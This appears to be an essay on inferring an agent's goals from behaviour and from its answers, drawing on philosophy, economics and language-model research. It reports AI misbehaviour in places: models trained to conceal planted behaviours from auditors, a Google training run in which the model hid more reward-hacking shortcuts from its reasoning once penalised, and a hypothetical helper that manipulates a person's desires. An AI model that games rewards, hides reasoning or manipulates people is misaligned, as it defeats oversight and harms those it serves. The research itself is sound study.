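The three best tools got the model to write outside its usual role, without looking inside it. Two of them built on techniques from a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues. The three tools also depended on a second language model to supply many varied prompts. Without it, the same techniques did no better than chat.

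Tools that used the model's activations helped in some cases. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. For models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, the rate stayed at about 34%.

These figures depend on the investigator as well as its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without improving the investigator's guesses, because the investigator hardly used the tool, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. A better investigator might therefore gain more from looking inside the agent.

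The test also covers only what a model does, and an observer needs to know more than that to separate goals from competence. One of the planted behaviours was making up citations. A model might do this because it aims to deceive or because it can't tell real citations from false ones, but the investigator could succeed by noticing the behaviour without identifying the cause. A harder test would use two models that make the same errors, one trained to make them on purpose and the other lacking the relevant knowledge, and have the investigator tell them apart.

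### Whether there is a goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any inspection could objectively measure an agent's goals. They argue that such a measurement only shows how well the observer's model fits the agent. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and the observer has to choose how specifically to describe the goal. The goal may also lie partly outside the mouse, which might be looking for something yellow without knowing about cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task, so the animals can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

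Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that different agents can have the same goal but represent it in completely different ways. To test whether probes could identify goals despite these differences, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. The probes did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

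The experiment shows only that these probes found no common code for the task across separately trained networks, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the choice of probe may explain this result. Probing was easier in Sokoban because those probes were trained and tested on activations from the same network. An observer could also run each of the 1,000 networks on both tasks and see which it did better.

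Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is stronger, but experiments can settle many of the differences between descriptions. Offering the mouse white cheese and yellow plastic would show whether it is looking for cheese or for something yellow. Feeding it first would show whether it runs because it is hungry. If two descriptions predict the same behavior in every situation and the same effects from every change to the mouse's brain, the observer can choose either, and the choice often makes no important difference.

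Alice's case is different, because a friend who wants to help her needs to know whether she is trying to win or lose. Assuming that her beliefs are mostly true can settle this, but that assumption comes from the observer, as Rajcic and Søgaard would expect. They accept that measures of goals can be useful in practice if people state such assumptions. They would rather study how agents behave in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to them. Such simulations could reveal dangerous behaviour before an agent causes harm, but they would only give Alice's friend more behaviour to interpret.

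## Asking the agent

A friend who can't tell from Alice's call whether she wants to win the hand could ask her. Her answer might reveal things that are hard to see in her behaviour. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) had a language model play 36 characters in a grid world. Each character combined one of four motives, such as wealth or speed, with one of nine moral outlooks, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". Programs that observed the characters' behaviour identified the motive at least 98% of the time, but the best program identified the outlook only 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A character might help a stranger out of kindness, to earn a favour or to build an alliance. Starace and Soule think an observer needs access to the agent's reasoning to tell these reasons apart, and could get it by, for example, talking to the agent.

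However, Alice's answer is also part of her behaviour. Formally, hearing a question is a state and each possible answer is an action, so her complete policy already includes everything she would say. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any goal fits any behaviour therefore covers answers too. An indifferent planner can produce both her call and the statement "I wanted to win", whatever her reward function is. The sign flip also still applies, because an agent that always does what is worst for it will give the worst answer too. The friend can learn about Alice's goal from her words only by assuming a link between the two.

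### Linking answers to goals

The simplest such assumption is truthfulness, which means that the agent correctly says what it wants. A weaker assumption allows false answers, as long as their errors are unrelated to the errors in the agent's choices. The observer can then treat an answer as one of several imperfect indicators of the agent's goals. Or the observer can reward the agent so that an honest answer is its best choice.

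Economists often use payment to elicit probabilities. Under the quadratic scoring rule, someone makes a guess and then states a probability q that the guess is right. The payment is

1 − (1 − q)² if the guess is right, and 1 − q² if it is wrong

Stating one's true belief always gives the highest average payment. For example, someone who is 70% sure can expect 0.79 from stating 0.7, 0.75 from stating 0.5 and 0.70 from stating 1.

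This shows that honesty is best for a person who wants as much money as possible on average. A competent person who wanted as little as possible would state 0, for an average of 0.30. But someone with that same goal who always picked the worst answer for achieving it would state 0.7, just like an honest person who wants money. Payment therefore makes the answer as ambiguous as any other choice. The same happens if a helper at the fork promises to open whichever branch the agent names. Payment can reveal beliefs when the observer already knows that the agent wants money and is competent at getting it, but it can't reveal an unknown goal by itself.

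Truthfulness can remove the sign flip because it concerns what the agent's words mean, regardless of what the agent gains by saying them.

### A truthful answer at the fork

Suppose the agent at the fork truthfully says, "I wanted to go right." Then R(left) − R(right) is negative. Its product with the sharpness is 1, so the sharpness must be negative too. Of the three pairs in the original table, only (−1, −1) remains, so a helper should block the left branch.

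The answer doesn't determine how large the sharpness is, because the pairs (−0.5, −2) and (−2, −0.5) also fit. The observer also needs to know how much the agent prefers right, in a unit that means the same thing for every agent being compared. For example, if the right branch is worth 2 units more than the left, the sharpness is −0.5. A rating out of 10 is less useful, because two agents with equally strong preferences may give different ratings, such as 8 and 6.

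Asking before every trip can also show which turns are mistakes. Suppose the agent says "left" each time and still turns right on 27% of trips. If it is truthful, those right turns are slips. But if it says "right" before each right turn, perhaps because the left path is muddy that day, it made no slips. The observer could not tell slips from changing wants using the percentages or the decision times. Asking may affect the turns, though, since an agent that has just said "left" may pay more attention to where it is going. The observer can check for this by comparing its turns on trips with and without the question.

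### Goals, beliefs and mistakes

A supervisor could ask the student who missed the deadline about their goal, their time estimate and any mistakes they made. The student might say, "I wanted to submit on time", "I thought it would take two weeks" and "I should have started earlier."

The supervisor can check the student's belief against the facts. If the student's papers usually take six weeks, the belief was false, and it explains the lateness without assuming a strange goal. The supervisor can't check what the student wanted in the same way, and can only observe more of the student's behaviour and ask more questions.

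The remark about starting earlier depends on both the student's goal and their competence, because it compares what the student did with something that would have served the goal better. Christiano's observer had a complete table of a person's behaviour but no labels of this kind. But the student made the remark after missing the deadline, and starting a month ahead may have been sensible given what they knew when they started. The remark may also just be polite.

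An assumption about the agent's answers can hold for one of these topics and fail for another. The student may be honest about the two weeks but hide a lack of interest in the paper. The same bias can also cause errors in both answers and choices. If the supervisor asks how long the next paper will take, the optimism that distorted the student's schedule will probably distort the estimate too.

### How measured expectations help

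Economists have often inferred preferences from choices by assuming that people's expectations are correct. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski argued that economists should instead ask people what probabilities they assign to events.

The doctor who waits for a higher risk of a heart attack before treating uninsured patients may care less about them or may underestimate their risk. Asking the doctor could help the observer tell which. Suppose the doctor treats insured patients once their risk reaches 20%, but uninsured patients only once it reaches 40%. The observer could ask the doctor to estimate the risk for an uninsured patient whose true risk is 40%. An answer of 20% would mean that the doctor applies the same standard to everyone but misjudges the risk. An answer of 40% would mean that the doctor cares less about missing this patient's heart attack. This works only if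 the doctor is honest, and a doctor who cares less about uninsured patients has an obvious reason to say 20%.

*Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (Foroughifar, 2021) combined choices and stated beliefs in an experiment with 151 people. In each round, participants saw the contents of two boxes, each holding ten black and white balls. A coin toss selected one box. A participant who saw a ball drawn from it guessed which box it was, then stated the probability that the guess was right.

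Suppose box X holds seven white balls, box Y holds four, and the ball is white. The probability that it came from X is 7/11, or 64%.

| Guess | Stated chance that the guess is right | Error |
|---|---|---|
| X | 64% | None |
| Y | 60% | False belief, followed by a choice that fits it |
| Y | 36% | Correct belief, followed by a choice that goes against it |
| X | 40% | False belief, followed by a choice that goes against it |

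Foroughifar needed both people's guesses and their beliefs about the boxes to locate the errors. An observer who saw only the guesses couldn't tell the second row from the third or notice that two errors cancelled out in the fourth, while one who saw only the beliefs would miss the error in the third. The third row counts as an error only because the goal was known. Two rounds, picked at random, paid $12 for a correct guess, so someone who thought Y was less likely had no good reason to choose it.

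Participants also played rounds in which they saw another person's guess instead of the ball. That person had seen a ball and had also been paid for accuracy, so the sensible choice was to copy the guess. Participants went against the evidence in 4.9% of rounds when they saw the ball and in 11.2% when they saw the other person's guess.

To find out why, Foroughifar varied what people knew about the other player. Their error rate was 14.5% when they saw only a person's guess and 9.4% when the guess came from a computer program whose rule they knew. When they saw both the person's guess and the ball behind it, their error rate was not significantly higher than on their own. The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from uncertainty about how other people turn what they see into a guess.

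Foroughifar didn't pay participants for the probabilities they stated. A pilot study did, using a version of the quadratic scoring rule, and the answers were not significantly different. This supports trusting unpaid answers about coloured balls, where nobody has much reason to lie, but it provides little evidence about whether to trust the doctor's answers.

### Where people's answers go wrong

People can answer truthfully only if they have a settled answer to give. In an American survey from 1948, Hyman and Sheatsley found that about twice as many people were willing to let Communist reporters into the United States when they were first asked about letting American reporters into the Soviet Union. The earlier question probably reminded people of fairness, but people may have been sincere in either case. An observer can detect this problem by asking different people the same questions in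 different orders, though this won't show which order reveals what they really want.

People also miss influences on their own choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons. An observer who believed their explanations would have inferred a preference for better knitting. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) found that people rate themselves as less prone to common biases than the average American. So people's reports of their own mistakes will tend to leave out biases, which are often what the observer most needs to know about.

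Even a careful and honest answer may change after a discussion. An observer who questioned Slovic and Tversky's subjects before and after the argument about rational choice would have gotten two different lists of mistakes from some of them, and a different argument might have produced a third. Choosing which list to use therefore requires a normative assumption, even if the later list seems better informed.

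### Preferences that researchers trained in

Researchers rarely know a person's true goal well enough to grade that person's answer, but they can train a preference into a language model and then ask the model about it.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model on records of its own behaviour to predict what it would do, and trained a second model on the same records to predict the first. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it had information about itself that the records did not contain. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model may have done this by simulating its own response. A simulated response would include the model's mistakes along with its preferences. Perfect self-prediction would therefore give an observer no more information than Christiano's complete table does.

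In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking about goals. They trained models to make risky economic choices, using examples that never described the choices as risky. When asked, the models described themselves as inclined to take risks.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) made the answers easier to grade by training OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose one flat or holiday over another, for example, according to random weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet. Because the weights were random, the models could not guess them from common sense. The correlation between the weights the models stated and those behind their choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. After further training to report the weights accurately, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

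Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked at when such accuracy appears. They trained Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. One was Gregor Samsa, who is shopping for a washing machine. The value of a machine x to him is

U(x) = Σ weight × attribute

with five attributes, such as noise and price, each scaled from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated a model's actual weights from its choices and, in separate conversations, asked it to state them. They never trained it to answer that question.

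Partway through training, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter model matched the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those it actually used. After three times as much training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to choose as intended long before it could accurately report how it was choosing, so good choices don't guarantee accurate reports.

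Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report the weights. For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between stated and actual weights ended up negative. An observer who trusted their reports would have made the same sign flip again, concluding that the models tended to choose against their own preferences.

These experiments don't test whether the models can report their own sharpness, meaning how consistently they follow their weights. Doubling all the weights would leave the correlations the same, so a model that stated its weights in the right proportions would score perfectly even if it couldn't report its sharpness. The models also had no known bias that they could confuse with a preference. A more demanding test would train both a bias and a preference into a model and ask it which was which.

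Atkinson and colleagues also asked whether a model's accurate reports come from the same information as its choices. They undid the changes made by training, one layer at a time, and found that this affected the model that reported accurately five or six layers earlier than the version from partway through training. They also took a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported badly and trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40, which made its reports markedly more accurate. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use it.

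This led to a way of checking reports without reading them. The researchers scored how much each learned part of a model contributed to its choices and to its reports, then measured how similar the two sets of scores were. The average similarity was 0.34 for 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 for 32 that did not. Unlike decoding a goal from activations, this method doesn't require knowing what any part represents. But all the accurate models were built on the later version of the 32-billion-parameter model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the measure may partly reflect other differences between the versions.

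### Noticing a change inside

Another way to know the truth about a model's internal state is to change its activations while it runs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added patterns representing particular concepts to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. The best model noticed about 20% of the time, and false alarms were rare.

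Singh and colleagues noticed that the model could pass this test just by detecting that something was unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

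Researchers found a simpler problem in experiments where models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. Programs that saw only the input text predicted some of these labels at least as well as the models did. In a related test, the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common answer. A report that anyone could produce from the input gives an observer no information beyond the input itself.

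Singh and colleagues say that introspection in a strong sense also requires a model to represent facts about its own internal states rather than merely react to them. Someone trying to infer a goal can be less strict. If a model's stated weights reliably match the ones it uses, they are informative even if the model learned them as facts about itself and never inspects its activations. But these stored facts can go out of date when the model's preferences change.

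*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compared eight models' reports of internal changes with their reports on matched sham trials. The reports were no better than guessing. Simple probes detected the same changes from the activations 95.8% and 75.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the information was present but did not reach the answers. A model trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly. In Qwen2.5 7B, the yes-or-no answers were at chance, but the confidence the model attached to them distinguished real changes from shams somewhat better than chance. An observer who asks only for a yes or no may therefore miss the limited information in the model's confidence.

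### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between what people say they want (stated preferences) and what they choose (revealed preferences). *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models and notes that people's stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers. When stated and revealed preferences disagree, either the statement is wrong or the choice was a mistake, and comparing them doesn't show which.

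The size of the disagreement also depends on how the researcher asks. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 language models. To get the stated ranking, they asked each model which of two values it put first. To get the revealed ranking, they had it choose what to do in 3,000 written dilemmas. These choices are hypothetical, so the "revealed" preferences are also a kind of answer.

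When the models had to pick a side in both tests, the correlation between the rankings they stated and the rankings implied by their choices varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because the stated ranking then left out comparisons where Llama had no clear preference. Much of the apparent gap between what Llama said and what it chose therefore came from forcing it to pick a side.

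When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. Some declined so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. A low correlation in this test may mean that a model has no settled order of values. If so, an observer who forces it to choose will infer preferences it doesn't have.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking of values into its instructions before showing it the dilemmas. If the models had merely failed to apply values they held, this reminder should have helped. It rarely did, and the Claude models' choices matched their stated values less well afterwards. This is some evidence against treating the choices as failures to apply their values, though a list of 16 values may just be hard to apply.

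### When training changes what an agent reports

An agent's answers can become less truthful when it gains something by changing them. Sheshadri and colleagues created this incentive on purpose when they trained models not to admit their hidden behaviours, but it can also arise by accident.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the written reasoning too. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

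Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty on the model's reasoning caused it to stop mentioning them in the first run.

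Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 26% more, or 1,260, at the end. The number it mentioned in its reasoning would fall from 888 to about 801, while the number it did not mention would rise from 112 to about 459. An observer who relied on the written reasoning would think the model was cheating less. Google found the increase because it also checked the solutions themselves for shortcuts. It cites this run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

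## Assumptions that people share about one another

Hardly anyone would conclude that the student who missed the deadline wanted to be late. People make such judgements constantly, usually without asking the person, and they often agree. But the theorem that any goal fits any behaviour applies to human observers too. Suppose Alice's friends watch her play a poker hand in which she already knows Bob's cards. If she folds when his are better, they will conclude that she wants to win. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who reason this way already assume a great deal. A player who wanted to lose, and always chose the wrong way to do it, would fold the same hands.

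According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people can infer one another's goals because they share normative assumptions, which they did not learn from observation. Some of these assumptions concern which goals are likely, and others concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

The claim that people did not learn these assumptions needs qualifying. A child who keeps hearing remarks like "she didn't mean to drop it" can learn how adults separate goals from mistakes, but the behaviour being judged can't show the child that the adults are right. Some of the assumptions also appear very early. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which 18-month-old infants offered to help adults whose plans had failed.

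### A prior that behaviour never tests

Bayes' rule shows what such assumptions do. For two planner-reward pairs, it says

odds after the behaviour = odds before × P(behaviour | first pair) / P(behaviour | second pair)

The last term is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an observer at the fork initially thinks the pair (1, 1), an ordinary preference for left, is 99 times as likely as its sign flip, (−1, −1). Both pairs give a left turn a probability of 73% and a right turn 27%. Each trip therefore multiplies the odds by 0.73 / 0.73 or 0.27 / 0.27, which both equal 1, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 however many trips the observer sees. A second observer who starts at 1 to 99 also stays there, so the two make the same predictions but continue to disagree about what the agent wants.

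Behaviour corrects a prior when the hypotheses predict different things. Suppose a third observer starts out thinking it 1,000 times more likely that the agent tosses a coin than that it has the pair (1, 1). The agent then goes left on 73 of 100 trips, which is about 59,000 times more likely if it has the pair than if it tosses a coin. The observer now thinks the pair is about 59 times more likely than the coin.

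People share some assumptions about one another that observing behaviour could disprove, such as that most people sleep at night. They also assume that people eat chocolate because they like it, which behaviour could not disprove, because people who hated chocolate and were bad at avoiding it would eat it too.

A prior of 99 to 1 is enough for a helper who only has to choose a branch, but it may not be enough for one who can change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a helper who can override someone's wishes, perhaps by manipulation or drugs, so that the person reliably pursues something else. One explanation is that the person is rational throughout and has a goal that includes the new pursuit once the change has happened. Another is that the person still has the old goal but no longer pursues it properly. Most people would choose the second explanation and call the change manipulation.

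Suppose a student left alone achieves 60 out of a possible 100 by their own standards. The helper could make the student crave a tidy desk. This craving is easy to satisfy completely, and tidying takes so little time that the student still achieves 59.8 by the old standards. Creating the craving is therefore worth 100 on the first account and 59.8 on the second, while leaving the student alone is worth 60 on both. Even if the helper gives the first account a probability of only 1%, creating the craving has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8 = 60.2, so the helper creates it. A probability below about 0.5% would prevent this, but the helper could then look for a craving that lowers the student's score by the old standards even less.

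### The principle of charity

In the 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson studied the related problem of how anyone could begin to interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, the interpreter seems caught in a circle, needing to know what the speaker believes to find out what a sentence means, and the other way round. Davidson's solution was to hold one steady while studying the other. Under his principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and works out the meanings from there.

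Suppose a speaker says the same unfamiliar sentence whenever it rains. The sentence may mean "it is raining", or it may mean "the weather is dry" if the speaker is always wrong about the weather. The second reading is a sign flip, with meaning in place of the goal and belief in place of competence, and the principle of charity rules it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence and correspondence. Roughly, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are consistent with one another and fit the speaker's surroundings.

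Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, applied charity to desires as well as beliefs. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed six principles for doing this. Under charity, the interpreter assumes that Karl believes and wants what he ought to. Under rationalization, the interpreter assumes that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. The other four principles mainly concern language.

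Karl need not share the interpreter's opinions. He may have seen misleading evidence, in which case the interpreter should ascribe to him the errors that anyone would have made in his place. Lewis suggested that the same way of learning from evidence should roughly produce the interpreter's beliefs from the interpreter's evidence and Karl's beliefs from Karl's evidence. Similarly, the same basic values should roughly account for both people's desires, given their different beliefs. The match need only be rough because upbringing also shapes people, and Karl's may have taught him to like raw eel. If the student's earlier papers were all short, an interpreter who applies this version of charity would treat the two-week estimate as an understandable error and the missed deadline as a mistake.

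Lewis accepted the objection that what Karl "ought" to want is only the interpreter's opinion, but he defended relying on it by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

He also had an explanation for why people share the principles. He thought they were common-sense platitudes that define words such as "belief" and "desire". On this view, someone who describes every success as a failed attempt at the opposite is misusing the word "want". That would account for much of the agreement between people, but it would not help a supervisor decide whose usage to follow when two people describe the same act differently.

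Lewis accepted that some cases, such as a compulsive thief's confused desires, have no single answer because no interpretation fits all the principles and several compromises are equally good. But he did not believe that two very different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved they could, he would conclude that a principle was missing. This makes his position hard to refute, since any counterexample becomes a reason to add another principle. It also suggests that people check the principles against verdicts they already accept.

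In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that three charitable interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would interpret the same person in three different ways. Lewis and Davidson hoped that decision theory would provide a stricter standard. Its theorems show that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, an observer can calculate probabilities and utilities that represent the person's beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that a method based on the existing theorems leaves more than one interpretation possible, does not apply to ordinary people, or needs information that the interpreter cannot have. They also mention another philosopher's objection that the physical facts fit a "bubble" interpretation, in which a person thinks it very unlikely that anything happens beyond their immediate surroundings and doesn't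 care about anything beyond them.

Daniel Dennett put more weight on prediction. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) says that a thing has beliefs and desires only in relation to the strategy of someone trying to explain and predict it. He called this strategy the intentional stance. The observer works out what the thing ought to believe, given its senses and history, and what it ought to want, given its needs, then predicts that it will act rationally. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett compares an Earthling who predicts people this way with a Martian who charts their physical paths. Dennett says the Earthling's success would seem miraculous to anyone who didn't know the strategy.

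This success shows that attributing goals captures a real pattern in behaviour. But it isn't evidence for a goal over its sign flip, because both predict the behaviour equally well. Dennett's strategy excludes the sign flip only because the observer starts by assuming what the agent ought to want.

### Models that write the assumptions down

Psychologists and computer scientists have turned some of these assumptions into programs and compared the programs' judgements with people's. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled false beliefs and temptation. Their agents may discount hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + k × d) of its value. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the agent takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth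 $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the 30th day comes.

The observer in this model doesn't know what the agent values, what it believes, whether and how steeply it discounts future rewards, whether it foresees its own temptation, or how noisy its choices are. The program gives every combination of these a prior probability and updates the probabilities together. In one example, an agent walks towards a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes into the shop instead. If the agent didn't foresee the temptation, it must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, because it set out for the cafe, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts when it passed them.

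Evans and colleagues then showed the program three trips. The agent ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at the cafe once, after a detour that avoided the doughnuts. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, whereas a model that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 27 (54%) said that the agent preferred the cafe. A split this close is better evidence that people find the case ambiguous than that they share the program's conclusion. The program's estimate rose above 59% when Evans and colleagues gave very noisy agents a lower prior probability.

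People's explanations depended on what they already knew. In another experiment, 120 people who had seen evidence that the agent liked the cafe, and who knew that the agent had accurate information, rated temptation as the best explanation of the walk that ended with doughnuts. People who knew neither of these things more often wrote that the agent hadn't known about a closer doughnut shop or preferred the one it chose. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation explains the walk only if the values of the cafe and the doughnuts lie within a narrow range.

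Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled agents that plan only a little way ahead. The agent explores a limited number of states, follows the most promising partial plan and then plans again. The observer keeps a list of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it. In the main test, an agent in a maze tries to get one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens only one door, so an agent that doesn't think ahead can lock itself out permanently.

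Eight people judged the agent's goal at several points on ten such journeys. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the program's and at 0.51 with a softmax model's. When an agent turned back to fetch a key it had overlooked, the people's and the program's judgements about which gem it wanted changed. The softmax model's did not, because it treats undoing earlier moves as fairly likely noise.

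*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two further kinds of mistake: an agent can take an action it didn't plan, or briefly confuse its goal with a similar one. In one example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell "paer". People and the paper's model both inferred that it wanted to spell "pear". A softmax model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". In another example, an agent used up a key on the way to a red gem and locked itself out. People recognised its goal as soon as it opened the first door, but the softmax model lowered the probability of the red gem at that point because the agent could no longer reach it.

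The correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 in the maze, with 18 participants, and 0.86 in the spelling task, with 27. Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's settings to maximise its correlation, but their full model also did well under most other settings. Participants were better at recognising goals than at describing mistakes. When there was a mistake, 81% noticed it in the maze and 70% in the spelling task, but people correctly identified slips of action only 20% of the time.

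These models capture how people choose among the explanations that the shared assumptions allow, but the experiments don't test those assumptions. In all three models the agent chooses or searches in favour of its goal, so the models assign zero probability to a sign flip from the start. Shah and colleagues made a similar but looser assumption when they started their learned planner near optimal. Participants in the maze and spelling tasks also had to choose from a list of gems or words, so they couldn't answer that the agent was trying to avoid the red gem.

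An inference can also match people's judgments and still be wrong, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separately tested their program's accuracy on five people whose goals the researchers knew. Three quarters of the way through, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze (33% by guessing) and 73% of the time in the spelling task (20% by guessing). So the assumptions work for people solving small puzzles with known goals. Applying them to someone whose goal is unknown means assuming that the person plans in a similar way.

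### Finding preferences in people's thoughts

Armstrong later proposed taking more of the assumptions from the person whose preferences are being inferred. In his approach, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an AI system does most of the inference, but people supply the assumptions and the method.

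Armstrong starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in their own mind between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. The system would identify these by considering how the person would answer short hypothetical questions that don't put them in an unusual state of mind. It would then weight each partial preference and add up the results. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights of other preferences. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these mental comparisons as a person's preferences is a normative assumption.

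Suppose the student's desire to publish the paper has a weight of 4 and the desire to rest tonight has a weight of 5, so resting wins by 1. But the student also wants to care less about comfort, which lowers the weight of resting to 3, and writing then wins by 1. Whether resting was a mistake therefore depends on how much the desire to care less about comfort should count.

The proposal's first step requires much of the interpretation that the assumptions were supposed to make possible. The system must already be able to interpret a person to recognise that a thought compares being rich with being poor. People's views about how to combine their preferences may also be less reliable than the preferences themselves, and some could be disastrous if a machine carried them out. Once the method is fixed, there is no separate record of what the person "really" wants to check the result against.

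A program could instead learn the shared assumptions from what people write and say about one another. But if it is trained only to predict, it may learn a more detailed description, closer to biology, that predicts better than a description of what people want. If it is trained to predict people's judgements of one another, its developers can test how well it does so, but that wouldn't test whether the assumptions behind those judgements are correct.

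### Replacing the prior with a measure of intelligence

Another approach avoids human judgement by looking for the goal that the agent pursues most intelligently. The idea is that a policy is intelligent if it achieves a simple goal in a way that no simple policy could match. For a given goal and set of beliefs,

score = cost of the cheapest policy that does at least as well − cost of the goal − cost of the beliefs

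The penalty for a policy or goal includes the length of the program that describes it and, in one version, the program's memory use and the logarithm of its running time. The penalty for beliefs measures how far they depart from a neutral starting point. The agent's intelligence is its highest score for any combination of goal and beliefs.

Suppose a chess program usually wins. The numbers below are invented, but show how the measure treats three accounts of it.

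| Goal ascribed to the program | Cost of goal and beliefs | Cheapest policy that does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1,000 | 1,300 | 300 |
| Lose | 1,000 | 50 | −950 |
| Make exactly the moves it makes | 1,300 | 1,300 | 0 |

The sign flip scores badly because moving at random is a simple way to lose at least as often as this program does. The greedy pair's reward function scores about 0 because it has to contain the whole policy. A reward of zero everywhere does no better, since even the simplest policy satisfies it perfectly. Unlike the preference for simple planner-reward pairs, the measure can exclude all three, because it requires a goal that is much simpler than the behaviour it explains.

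But the measure does so by assuming that an agent wants what it is good at getting. Evans and colleagues mention people who smoke every day while wishing to quit. Such people may be very good at obtaining cigarettes and very bad at giving them up, so the measure would tend to treat smoking as their goal. The measure also can't identify the agent's goal at the fork. Always going left is about the simplest possible policy, and it serves an agent that prefers left better than going left 73% of the time. By this measure, the agent therefore shows no intelligence in pursuing either branch.

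A high score also does not guarantee a unique goal. One hopeful conjecture is that two goals can both explain a sufficiently intelligent agent only if acting on one would also serve the other almost perfectly.

### Shared errors and unfamiliar agents

Armstrong and Mindermann describe differences between cultures and individuals, which show that people share only some of their assumptions about one another. Observers' assumptions may overlap a lot when they watch someone reach for a cup, but only a little when they watch someone give up a career to look after a parent. One observer might call that person devoted, and another might call them short-sighted.

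Agreement between people is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 100 observers start with odds of 99 to 1 at the fork and watch an agent whose true pair is (−1, −1). All of them will wrongly conclude that it prefers left. Because they started with the same prior and saw the same trips, the other 99 opinions add no evidence to the first.

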